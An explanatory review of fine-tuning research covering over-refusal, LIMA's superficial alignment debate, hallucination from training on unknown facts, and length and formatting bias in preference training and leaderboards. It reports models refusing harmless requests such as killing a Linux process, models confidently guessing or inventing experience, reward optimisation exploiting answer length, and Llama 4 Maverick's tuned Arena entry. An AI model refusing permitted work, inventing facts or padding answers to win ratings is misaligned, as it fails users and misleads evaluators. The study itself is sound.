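All four open base models were most susceptible when the paragraph came from the assistant. After instruction tuning, all but Qwen2.5 7B were most susceptible when it came in a separate user message. This change suggests that tuning gave the user's words more weight, though it doesn't prove that tuning made models more gullible overall. Adding a warning about misinformation to the model's standing instructions helped GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but made no significant difference to the open models.

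Developers can't simply train this tendency away, because users often want it. Someone who pastes in a contract and asks for the notice period wants the answer in that contract, even if most contracts differ. Ouyang and colleagues counted it as progress that InstructGPT made up information in such tasks 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. To teach a model both to rely on supplied text and to question it, a dataset would also need examples in which the text is wrong and a good answer points this out.

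### Refusing to "kill" a Linux process

A curator's rule can also apply to more requests than the curator intended. In 2023, people commonly tested chat models by asking how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a program. Lambert reproduces a reply in which the model declined to help harm "Linux processes or any other living being". Later that year, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused a similar question about stopping Python programs on a server. Complaints about such refusals were most prominent around the release of Meta's Llama 2 chat models.

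A mismatch between a dataset's prompts and what users ask could lead a model to refuse harmless requests even if every training example were sensible. Suppose 500 prompts in a dataset contain the word "kill". In 480 of them someone asks about violence and the example answer refuses, while the other 20 concern software and the example answer helps. A model that refuses every request containing the word would match 96% of these examples. But if 90% of such requests from programmers concern software, the model would be wrong to refuse 90% of the time.

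Lambert thinks it is inaccurate to blame RLHF itself for these failures. Developers set the balance between safety and other abilities in their guidelines for curating data, and training then implemented that balance imperfectly. Instructions added at deployment could also contribute. He reports that such refusals have become less prominent as developers have narrowed the range of harms they train against and built benchmarks for excessive refusal.

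The accepted remedy is to change the training data, for instance by adding harmless requests that contain alarming words. Lambert warns that this can be much harder for a company that fine-tunes someone else's finished chat model, and that starting from the base model often works better. A company that starts from the base model has to supply its own examples of when to refuse.

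## Can fine-tuning data teach knowledge, or mainly a way of answering?

A company that fine-tunes a base model on its own examples has to decide how many to write. If the model learned nearly everything it needs in pretraining, a small dataset that shows it how to reply may be enough. If fine-tuning also has to supply facts or skills, the same dataset could produce a model that sounds like a good assistant but often gives wrong answers.

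### LIMA's 1,000 examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *LIMA* that fine-tuning mostly teaches a way of replying. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means turning a base model into an assistant. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that fine-tuning teaches the model which of the formats it has already seen to use with people. If so, they reasoned, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

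The researchers tested this with 1,000 examples. They took 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 stories from a Reddit forum and 50 items from a research dataset. They wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers shared the style of a helpful assistant. For instance, the researchers dropped Stack Exchange answers that were under 1,200 characters or written in the first person. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, without any preference data or reinforcement learning, and called the result LIMA.

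For each of 300 prompts, crowdworkers compared an answer from LIMA with one from another model and either chose the better one or marked neither as significantly better.

| Compared with | LIMA better | Neither significantly better | LIMA worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI, trained with RLHF) | 44% | 21% | 35% |
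| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |

Zhou and colleagues reported that LIMA's answers were equivalent to GPT-4's or preferred to them in 43% of cases, a figure that adds the first two columns together. GPT-4 also had different pretraining, so this comparison can't isolate what fine-tuning contributed. The comparison with Alpaca 65B is cleaner because both models started from LLaMA 65B. Alpaca's training set had 52,000 examples, so the result is good evidence that crowdworkers can prefer answers from a model fine-tuned on a small, carefully chosen dataset to those from a model fine-tuned on a much larger one.

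Two smaller experiments also fit the hypothesis. When the researchers added 30 example conversations to the training data, the share of excellent replies in ten test chats rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty conversations are hardly enough to teach a model to converse from scratch, so it probably had the ability already. In the other experiment, which used a smaller LLaMA model, training on up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the answers, as graded by ChatGPT, but filtering the examples for quality raised the grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

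### What a preferred answer leaves out

The forum post *MetaAI* criticized the paper for relying on such judgements. Its author argued that users care whether code runs or whether a chatbot could pass a medical exam, and that the paper included no standard test of either. The author also objected to counting ties with wins, and estimated that crowdworkers forced to choose would have picked LIMA over GPT-4 29% of the time. Comparing one answer per prompt also reveals little about reliability. A chatbot that usually answers slightly better but abuses the user one time in ten could win most comparisons, even though it is the worse chatbot. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that an unlucky sample from LIMA could be weak.

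Some readers thought the post went too far. One replied that people's judgements are generally better than benchmarks, which may have leaked into training data or contain errors. Another said that this kind of fine-tuning was very unlikely to raise scores on knowledge tests anyway, which, if true, supports the hypothesis.

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On new problems, the LIMA model got 14.7% right and the GSM8K model got 46.5% right. When GPT-4o compared their answers using the LIMA researchers' judging instructions, it rated the less accurate LIMA model's answers better 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K model's better 0.24% of the time.

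The judge was GPT-4o rather than a crowdworker, and a person who checked the arithmetic might have chosen differently. On factual questions that take several steps, GPT-4o preferred the more accurate model by 57% to 20%. But the mathematics result shows that an assistant's manner can hide wrong answers from a judge. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues found in *Long Is More for Alignment* that models trained on the 1,000 longest answers in standard datasets beat models trained on hand-picked data like LIMA's when other language models judged, so such comparisons may partly reward length.

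### Which words change

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning shows more directly what the training does. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had the chat version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 prompts. At every position in each answer, they gave the base version the same prompt and the answer up to that point. The base model ranked the chat model's next token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%.

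Most of the tokens that differed between the base and fine-tuned models concerned style or safety, such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember". In an answer about the smallest dog breed, "Chihuahua" was also the base model's first choice. The differences were largest at the start of answers and shrank later.

These percentages overstate how similar the two models would be in use, because the base model always continued from words the chat model had written. If the models agreed 77.7% of the time independently at each position, they would produce the same ten tokens in a row only about 8% of the time. One early difference, such as starting with a list instead of another question, can change the rest of the answer.

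This led Lin and colleagues to try steering the base model without any training. Their method, URIAL, puts about 1,000 tokens of general instructions and three example exchanges before the user's prompt. On a five-point scale, mostly judged by GPT-4, the base version of Mistral 7B scored 4.63 with URIAL, compared with 4.44 for Mistral's own fine-tuned version. The base version of Llama 2 7B, a weaker model, scored 4.33 with URIAL, below its chat version's 4.47. Open models did poorly at mathematics and code with or without URIAL, and Lin and colleagues said that such tasks may still need fine-tuning.

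In one case, fine-tuning seems to have made the model lose a fact. Asked whether Facebook had changed its name, base Mistral with URIAL gave the new name, while the fine-tuned version answered that it had not. Lin and colleagues also cite an experiment in which fine-tuning Llama 13B on Self-Instruct data lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, from 42.5 to 30.3.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate style from everything else. They took a base Llama 2 model and trained only its output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. They trained it to match the chat version's probabilities. This could change which words the model chose but not how it processed the question.

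The new output layer alone stopped the unsafe and toxic answers in the tests. On average, it recovered 78% of the chat model's improvement on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 58% of its improvement on GSM8K. In one problem about the price of pastries, the altered model copied the chat model's orderly steps and multiplied every item correctly, but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model got the correct total, $694. The layout still helped, since the base model had added three prices without multiplying at all.

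The output layer may be the wrong place to separate style from substance. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that post-training (everything done to a model after pretraining) changed weights in the early layers and affected how the model draws on a text when processing a question about it. In some models, including Gemma 3, less information was available at the point of answering than before post-training. A model can therefore keep its representation of a text but get worse at using it.

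### More examples and shorter programs

Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the number of training examples from 100 to as many as 10,000, using Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models. Scores on mathematics, code, instruction-following and multi-step questions rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

$$P\propto D^{1/b}$$

If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by $10^{1/5}\approx1.58$, taking a model from 20% to 32%, and another tenfold increase would take it to 50%. The law must eventually stop holding, because no score can exceed 100%. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. A developer who stopped at 100 after reading a few well-formatted answers would have stopped much too early.

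This looks like a refutation of LIMA, and Raghavendra and colleagues called the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replied that the hypothesis had never specified how good the adapted model had to be. They proposed measuring the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a chosen score:

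$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{length}(P):\text{score}(P_\theta)\geq\delta\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score, $\theta$ the model's weights and $P_\theta$ a program that can use those weights. The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of extra weights. The researchers compressed prompts and examples with the model itself, so a token with probability $p$ under the model takes up about $-\log_2 p$ bits. A token with probability 0.5 takes up one bit, and an example of 100 such tokens takes up 100. Text therefore takes up fewer bits when the model can predict it well.

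Before adaptation, the three pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K's problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) was enough to raise the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes, roughly 275 times as long, raised it to 78.4%. Following instructions in IFEval took more information, and the models reached their best scores with programs of a little over a megabyte. Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, so all these lengths are upper bounds.

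The power law and the short programs mostly show the same pattern, in which a little information gives a strong base model most of its improvement and each further gain takes much more. Even so, going from 72.2% to 78.4% accuracy removes more than a fifth of the errors, which would matter to anyone relying on the answers. Raghavendra and colleagues treat such gains as evidence that fine-tuning teaches more than style. Vergara-Browne and colleagues still count the adaptation as superficial if a short program reaches a good score, even one well below the maximum. They also reject Chen and colleagues' focus on the output layer, because training only that layer produced neither short programs nor high accuracy.

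Full post-training greatly reduces the size of the program needed to reach the best scores. The mathematics score for the pretrained version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, levelled off only with a program of about 6 gigabytes, while anything beyond about a kilobyte made little difference for the post-trained version. This could be partly because its developers had included training data from the same benchmarks, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge.

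School mathematics depends on a method that works for many problems, but a model that learns where one town is can't use that fact to work out where another is.

### How a true answer teaches a model to guess

Suppose an annotator correctly answers the question "Where is Benedict located?" with "Hubbard County", but the model has no reliable record of this place. Before fine-tuning, it might output Louisiana or Texas and give "Hubbard County" a probability of 1 in 10,000. Treated as one token, the annotator's answer adds about 9.2 to the SFT loss, so training strongly increases its probability.

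The model can lower that loss by storing the link between Benedict and Hubbard County, which helps with one question. It can also become more likely to name a specific place whenever a question mentions an unfamiliar one. This lowers the loss on every similar example, and it makes "I don't know" less likely because the dataset contains no answers of that kind. When a user later asks about another obscure town, the model names a plausible county as confidently as the annotator did, even though it hasn't learned where the town is.

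The annotator had grounds for the answer, which was true, but a model that doesn't know the answer is guessing when it writes the same words. Conversely, if an annotator writes "I'm not sure" about something the model does know, training teaches the model to withhold a correct answer. Whether an example teaches honesty or invention depends on what a particular model knows, so a curator can't tell by reading the dataset, and examples that suit one model may harm another.

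### An experiment with unknown facts

By 2023, several researchers, including Schulman, had suggested that fine-tuning on new facts encourages hallucination (confident false statements). Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using short questions about people, places and organisations on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model.

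They first tested what the model knew by asking it each question with ten different prompts. For each prompt, they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. They called a fact "highly known" if the most likely answer was right with all ten prompts, and "maybe known" if it was right with some but not all. A fact was "weakly known" if only random samples were right, and "unknown" if all 170 answers were wrong. About 36% of the facts were unknown by this measure.

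The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large sets of different facts and tested them on questions not in the training data. They recorded accuracy at the best stopping point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and again after 50 passes.

| Facts in the training data | Accuracy at best stopping point | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% |
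| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Natural mix of all four | 43.5% | 41.8% |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the best stopping point it had learned few of them, and training on them had done little damage. As it learned more of them, it started getting other things wrong. On questions the original model had reliably answered correctly, the copy trained on unknown facts scored 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes.

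Gekhman and colleagues summarised the effect across all mixtures of known and unknown facts with a linear formula:

$$\text{Accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned. If the training set is half known and half unknown facts, the formula gives a score of about 40.6% for a model that has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% once it has learned the unknown ones too.

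The table also shows that training on facts the model half knew worked better than training on facts it knew perfectly, mainly because it taught the model to answer other questions it half knew the answers to. Neither side of the LIMA debate would have predicted this from style alone, because all the examples had the same simple format. The choice of facts therefore affected how well the model used its existing knowledge.

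One remedy is to remove unknown facts from the training data, which the developers of Llama 3 tried to do by matching examples to what the model had learned in pretraining. Another is to keep the questions about unknown facts but change their answers to "I don't know". In a dataset where half the facts were unknown to the model, this raised accuracy on the questions it answered from 43.0% to 61.8%, and further training no longer lowered it. However, the model answered only 58.7% of questions. Out of every 100, it got about 36 right and 22 wrong and declined 41, whereas the model trained on the original answers got 43 right and 57 wrong. Someone checking a drug interaction would probably want the cautious version, though someone playing a quiz might not.

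Gekhman and colleagues used one model, short answers and, in the worst cases, far more passes through the data than most developers would make. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites later controlled studies that also found more hallucination after training on unknown facts in long answers and in ordinary instruction data.

The cause is less settled. Gekhman and colleagues found that training on unknown facts about where things are located also worsened answers about who founded them, which suggests that the model had learned a general habit of guessing. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes more of the harm to interference between similar facts. After learning that "Bergadena", an invented name that sounds like a city, is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Teaching it that code names such as "Loc_fcfb42" are in Greece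 caused no such mistakes, even with many new facts. If a habit of guessing were the whole explanation, the code names should have caused mistakes too.

Both mechanisms could operate, but they need different remedies. Teaching a model to admit ignorance addresses guessing. For interference, the 2026 experiments tested two remedies. Freezing some of the parameters protected old facts but stopped the model from learning new ones. Self-distillation, which penalises the model for drifting from its own earlier outputs, let it learn the new facts and keep the old ones.

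### Imitating a stronger model

A developer who can't afford annotators can collect a stronger model's answers and train on those. In 2023, many groups did this with ChatGPT's answers, and Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues examined the results in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. The imitation models impressed annotators, but their factual performance barely changed. Lin and colleagues concluded from the study that producing factual content depends on a strong base model.

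The reasons are much the same as in the Benedict example. ChatGPT's tone appears in every answer, so a small model can learn it from a few hundred. Each fact may appear only once, and many will be missing from the small model. A better-informed teacher can even make things worse. Gekhman and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on answers written either by a pretrained model or by a version that could look things up. The looked-up answers presumably contained more facts, but training on them made the resulting model less factual.

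Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, works better when the student is trained on more than the final answer. If a teacher gives three possible answers probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, its written reply contains only one of them, and the student learns to state that one with confidence. A student trained on the probabilities can learn that the answer is uncertain. According to *PRISM* (2026), a fine-tuning paper unrelated to the PRISM preference dataset, such softer targets reduce overconfidence. Closed models usually don't provide full probabilities, so imitators have often had only text to train on.

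A reasoning trace, the steps a model writes out to reach its answer, also gives the student more to learn from. Each step is part of the target text, so training covers the method as well as the conclusion. Raghavendra and colleagues used worked GSM8K solutions, which have the same form. Training on 1,000 of them made the model about three times as accurate at mathematics as training on LIMA's examples did. People wrote those solutions, so this is only indirect evidence about traces from a model.

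It is harder to know whether traces teach a model to reason or bring out an ability it already had. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) concludes that reasoning may be less superficial than earlier work on chat style suggested. On the other hand, a 545-byte program, which is too small to teach much, was enough for Olmo 3 32B to solve most of GSM8K's problems. The answer may also differ between base models, since they were pretrained on different amounts of mathematics. In either case, traces are a poor way to supply missing facts, because a model cannot work out by reasoning that Benedict is in Hubbard County.

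### Further training on domain text

A law firm that wants a model to know its field can continue pretraining it on contracts and case notes. The example answers in a fine-tuning dataset usually state a fact once, in one wording, in reply to one question, while a large collection of documents may mention the same clause hundreds of times, along with its exceptions and the cases that tested it.

Raghavendra and colleagues compared several ways of giving Llama 3 8B new information. They collected 100 news events from after the model's training data ended and wrote two questions about each: a direct one, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a harder one, such as who that artist's father is. They tested the base model and a copy they had first fine-tuned to answer multi-step questions about older facts.

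| How the model got the news | Base model: direct | Base model: multi-step | Tuned copy: direct | Tuned copy: multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 12% | 32% | 27% |
| Further pretraining on the events | 35% | 16% | 34% | 39% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 65% | 37% | 81% | 55% |
| The event supplied in the prompt | 49% | 34% | 86% | 71% |

Raw text did worst of the three methods. On direct questions, the comparison favours fine-tuning because the model had trained on the same questions. Multi-step questions are a better test, and raw text came last there too. But a corpus of 100 events is tiny and lacks the repetition that makes a large corpus useful, and with only 100 questions, differences of a few points mean little. The clearest pattern is that practice at using facts helped with facts supplied later. The tuned copy beat the base model on multi-step questions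 whichever method was used to supply the news.

Domain text can also be combined with example answers. *Stick to What You Know* describes teaching a model relevant facts through further pretraining before supervised fine-tuning. The facts in annotators' answers are then no longer new to the model, so the examples should teach it to use those facts, with less risk of teaching it to guess.

A single pass through 100 million tokens of contracts would take roughly nine times as much computation as fine-tuning the same model on LIMA's dataset, which had about 750,000 tokens, or 11 million over 15 passes. The developer may then have to teach the model to hold a conversation again, since training on contracts doesn't reinforce that ability. Starting from a finished chat model doesn't avoid such problems. When Raghavendra and colleagues tried to fine-tune Llama 3's chat version on the news events,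 it kept refusing questions about anything after its cutoff date, and attempts to overcome this made its behaviour worse.

Training on new text may also make a model forget what it already knew. In the experiments with invented cities, the model forgot more when the new facts overlapped more with stored ones, and a specialist's documents are full of names and terms that resemble familiar ones. Those experiments used question-and-answer training, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to raw text. For a question about one contract, it is usually simpler to put the contract in the prompt. The tuned copy got its best multi-step score with the relevant event in its prompt, but the researchers always supplied the right event, and a real system would have to find the right document first.

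### What a small dataset can do for a user

A thousand good examples can meet needs that a strong base model already comes close to meeting, such as answering a question instead of adding more questions, keeping a suitable tone, responding as part of a conversation and setting out a recipe in order. They can also help the model state facts it has partly learned. A developer can check for such facts in advance by asking the base model the same question many times, as Gekhman and colleagues did. If the right answer sometimes appears, fine-tuning may make it dependable. If it never appears, example answers will mostly teach the model to sound knowledgeable.

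The same thousand examples only appear to meet a need for correct arithmetic, obscure facts or recent news, and one of LIMA's answers shows how convincing that appearance can be. A user wanted to drug a neighbour's barking dog, and the model replied that it had used Benadryl to quiet dogs before and that it worked pretty well. Zhou and colleagues printed the reply as an example of unsafe advice, but the model had also invented the experience and described it in the reassuring tone of a helpful stranger. A vet would immediately recognise the reply as unreliable, but people mostly ask such questions because they don't know the answer, so they have little to judge by except the tone.

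## Why do fine-tuned models become long-winded and heavily formatted?

A reader who can't check an answer's facts can still see how long it is and how tidy it looks. Preference training tends to make answers longer and tidier. In *Beyond “Just Style”*, an appendix to his textbook, Lambert calls this chattiness, which covers both growing length and heavy use of lists, bold type, emojis and other formatting. He compares how two versions of Tülu 3 70B answered the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" One was trained only on example answers, and the other was then trained further with DPO on preference pairs.

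The first version's answer was four paragraphs of plain prose, about 290 words. The second's was about 550 words, with 13 list items and 15 phrases in bold. Both answers define the method, contrast it with ordinary reinforcement learning, mention robots and games, and warn that human feedback is costly and inconsistent. The longer one usefully explains that people compare pairs of outputs and that the system infers a reward function from their choices, whereas the shorter one mentions preferences only in a list of kinds of feedback. But this explanation is the fourth of five numbered points, where a hurried reader could miss it. The developers used a version of DPO that controls for length, so ordinary DPO might have produced an even longer answer.

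### From a slight preference to a strong habit

In Lambert's explanation, people who judge answers quickly choose the longer one somewhat more often because it can seem more thorough, helpful or trustworthy. A reward model then learns to predict these choices. One answer may have lost because of a wrong date and another because it ignored an instruction, but every pair differs in length, so length is an easy cue to learn. When the language model trains against the reward model, it can reliably raise its score by adding words.

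In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured these steps on three datasets, using 7-billion-parameter models. In WebGPT, people chose between answers to questions. In Stack, upvotes on Stack Exchange determined which answer counted as better. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, and the prompts determined which counted as better. For instance, an answer counted as worse if its prompt had asked for an unhelpful reply.

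| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward-model score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer after PPO, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the rise in score that length does not explain | 2% | 53% | 27% |

For the last row, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, answers of a given length scored hardly any better after training, so nearly all the improvement in score came from longer answers.

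The data favors longer responses only slightly, but the reward models favor them strongly. Singhal and colleagues found that the models' confidence stayed low on most pairs throughout training. In the pairs where confidence was high, the longer response was usually the preferred one, and when the models were confidently wrong, they had usually picked the longer response.

Training can then amplify a slight preference, just as it can turn a 60–40 split among annotators into 98–2. Under the same assumptions, if a reward model has learned only that the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time, the language model will write the longer answer about 91% of the time.

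Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated annotators preferred the resulting answers to the SFT model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. The simulated annotators were language models and may have favoured length themselves. However, length alone doesn't explain the result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers was longer on average than the length-trained model's answer (141 tokens compared with 118), but was preferred only 48% of the time. The researchers suspected that the KL penalty had ruled out repetitive filler and pushed the model towards more descriptive answers.

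The researchers dropped pairs from the data until longer and shorter answers won equally often, but this helped only in some cases. After this change, the Stack model wrote shorter answers than it had before PPO, and the simulated annotators preferred them to those from ordinary PPO. On WebGPT, the rebalanced reward model predicted people's choices little better than chance. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still followed length almost as closely as before.

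Using language models to label preference data can add to the problem. According to Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2*, many open datasets in 2024 relied on GPT-4 to choose the better answer, and GPT-4 tended to favour answers similar to its own in length and style. The preferred answers therefore often came from an OpenAI model and the rejected ones from weaker open models. Training on such pairs amplifies every difference between the two groups, including style. A KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent this, because a model can change its style substantially while staying within the limit.

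Reward models may have improved since then. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of large-scale preference modelling, suggests that such models gradually overcome length bias. People still tend to choose the longer answer, though. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in autumn 2026 in which ten AI systems each fine-tuned the same Nvidia base model, with no person choosing the training data. Visitors to a conference and a website then compared the models' answers without knowing which model wrote each. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes in the first round. It won 57% of the time when less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when more than 6.7 times as long. Some of the short answers were probably incomplete, since more than a fifth of the lowest-rated model's answers were under 150 characters. PRISM-X, the experiment with returning participants, also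 found that people favoured longer opening answers.

### How leaderboards rewarded length

The most popular tests of chat models also gave higher scores to longer answers, so a developer could not rely on them to catch padding. In AlpacaEval, a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, compared a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and the score was how often the tested model won. Its makers had not corrected for length because the people in their data also favoured longer answers.

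Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily a developer could exploit this. The baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo, has a 50% win rate against itself by definition. That rose to 64.3% when they asked it for as much detail as possible and fell to 22.9% when they asked it to be concise. Lambert describes several 2024 papers whose small models seemed to match or beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval but did not perform as well in real use.

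To correct for length, Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the judge's choices. In slightly simplified notation, the probability that a model beats the baseline on instruction $x$ is

$$P(\text{win}\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\theta+\phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta_x}{s}+\psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline. $\Delta_x$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of such differences, and $\phi$ measures how much length affects the judge's choice. The tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less. $\gamma_x$ is how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and $\psi$ measures how much that matters for this model. After fitting the regression, they set $\Delta_x$ to zero and recalculated the win rate to estimate what it would have been if both answers had been the same length.

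Suppose a model is as good as the baseline, so $\theta$ and $\psi$ are zero, but always writes answers one standard deviation longer. If $\phi$ is 0.8, the length term is $0.8\times\tanh(1)\approx0.61$, and the model wins 65% of the time. Without the length term, it wins 50%.

The correction narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote comparatively short answers, rose 20 places, while a Mistral model that Snorkel AI had tuned on preferences fell eight. But the corrected score can still be gamed. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on how long it was told to make its answers.

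Dubois and colleagues checked their correction against Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The correction raised the correlation between the two rankings from 0.94 to 0.98. However, this only shows that the corrected score agreed better with Arena's visitors, who had a length bias of their own. Later that year, LMSYS, the organisation behind the site, published its own correction in *Does style matter?* (2024).

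LMSYS added four features to the Bradley-Terry regression that Arena already used to rank models: the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, bold phrases and lists. It divided each difference by the total for both answers, so 500 tokens against 520 counts as a small gap (0.02) and 20 against 40 as a large one (0.33). Huang and colleagues later applied the same method to their own vote data.

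| Style feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold phrases | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

A coefficient of 0.249 means that, between two equally good models, an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of the time. The RSI Arena estimates come from only 795 votes in one round and 1,096 in the other, so the differences between rounds may be due to chance. List items were the only feature with a clearly positive effect in both rounds.

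After the 2024 style correction, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* attributes GPT-4o mini's high rank to its distinctive lists and line breaks, and to Claude refusing slightly too many requests. A style correction can adjust for the lists, but not for the votes a model loses by refusing. According to Huang and colleagues, Arena has shown the style-controlled ranking by default since May 2025.

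Voters also prefer enthusiastic answers. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used a language model to classify the tone of answers and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. When Arena also controlled for tone and emojis, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell noticeably.

### Llama 4 Maverick on Arena

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and announced that Maverick, one of its models, had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena, enough for second place. The score came from what Meta called an experimental chat version, not the model that people could download. Lambert describes the experimental version's answers as long, full of emojis and relentlessly enthusiastic, and the released model's tone as reasonable.

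Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons. Its answers were consistently longer and more formatted, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Arena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a model customised for human preference. Arena also changed its rules. The released Maverick then entered the ranking far lower, in 32nd place according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

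Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's defence that Arena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. Meta said it tested many versions. But a developer choosing a model from the leaderboard would have expected the downloaded version to behave like the one that earned the score.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argued that the problem went beyond one model. A few companies could test many private versions on Arena and publish only the best result, and Meta had tested 27 before Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each measured score had a random error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. If the versions also differ in style, picking the winner selects whichever style visitors like most. The study estimated that training on even a limited amount of Arena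 data could produce a relative improvement of up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena's questions.

Arena objected that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, although it had not followed this rule for Llama 4. Such a rule would prevent a company from advertising one model and shipping another, but the company could still release a model whose style it had chosen for Arena's visitors.

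### How many people want a short answer?

Although more votes favour longer answers, a sizeable minority favour shorter ones. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) gave GPT-4o the question, both answers and the visitor's choice for each of 18,319 Chatbot Arena votes, and asked it to infer the likely reasons for the choice. It produced 4,469 different descriptions, which they grouped into broader categories. The 21 categories that each appeared in at least 1% of the votes covered more than 89% of the descriptions.

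| Inferred reason | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 48.2% |
| Thoroughness | 39.2% |
| Accuracy | 28.5% |
| Conciseness | 15.3% |
| Relevance | 15.1% |
| Engagement | 11.2% |

Most votes had two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The voters never stated their reasons. Vodrahalli and colleagues asked 50 other people to select plausible explanations for a sample of votes, and they selected GPT-4o's explanations more than 70% of the time. This supports the categories but doesn't show what the original voters were thinking.

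Votes for thoroughness were more than twice as common as votes for conciseness, so a model trained on all the votes together will tend towards longer answers. The researchers fine-tuned two small models with DPO on only the votes they had labelled as preferring concise answers, and average answer length fell by about 60%. The answer to one question about making models interpretable changed from a numbered list of techniques to a single paragraph. The Arena data therefore already contained the information needed to train a terser model, but pooling the votes had obscured it. The researchers scored the new models on conciseness and did not measure whether the shorter answers left out something people needed.

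The shares describe votes rather than types of people, since the same person may want a brief answer to a factual question and a detailed holiday plan. Conciseness was most common for general knowledge and sports, and thoroughness for politics and for agriculture and food. Suppose half of all requests need 50 words and the other half need 450. A model that always writes 250 words matches the average but never gives the length needed. Raising or lowering its average length would only change which users get unsuitable answers, so the model has to learn which requests need short ones.

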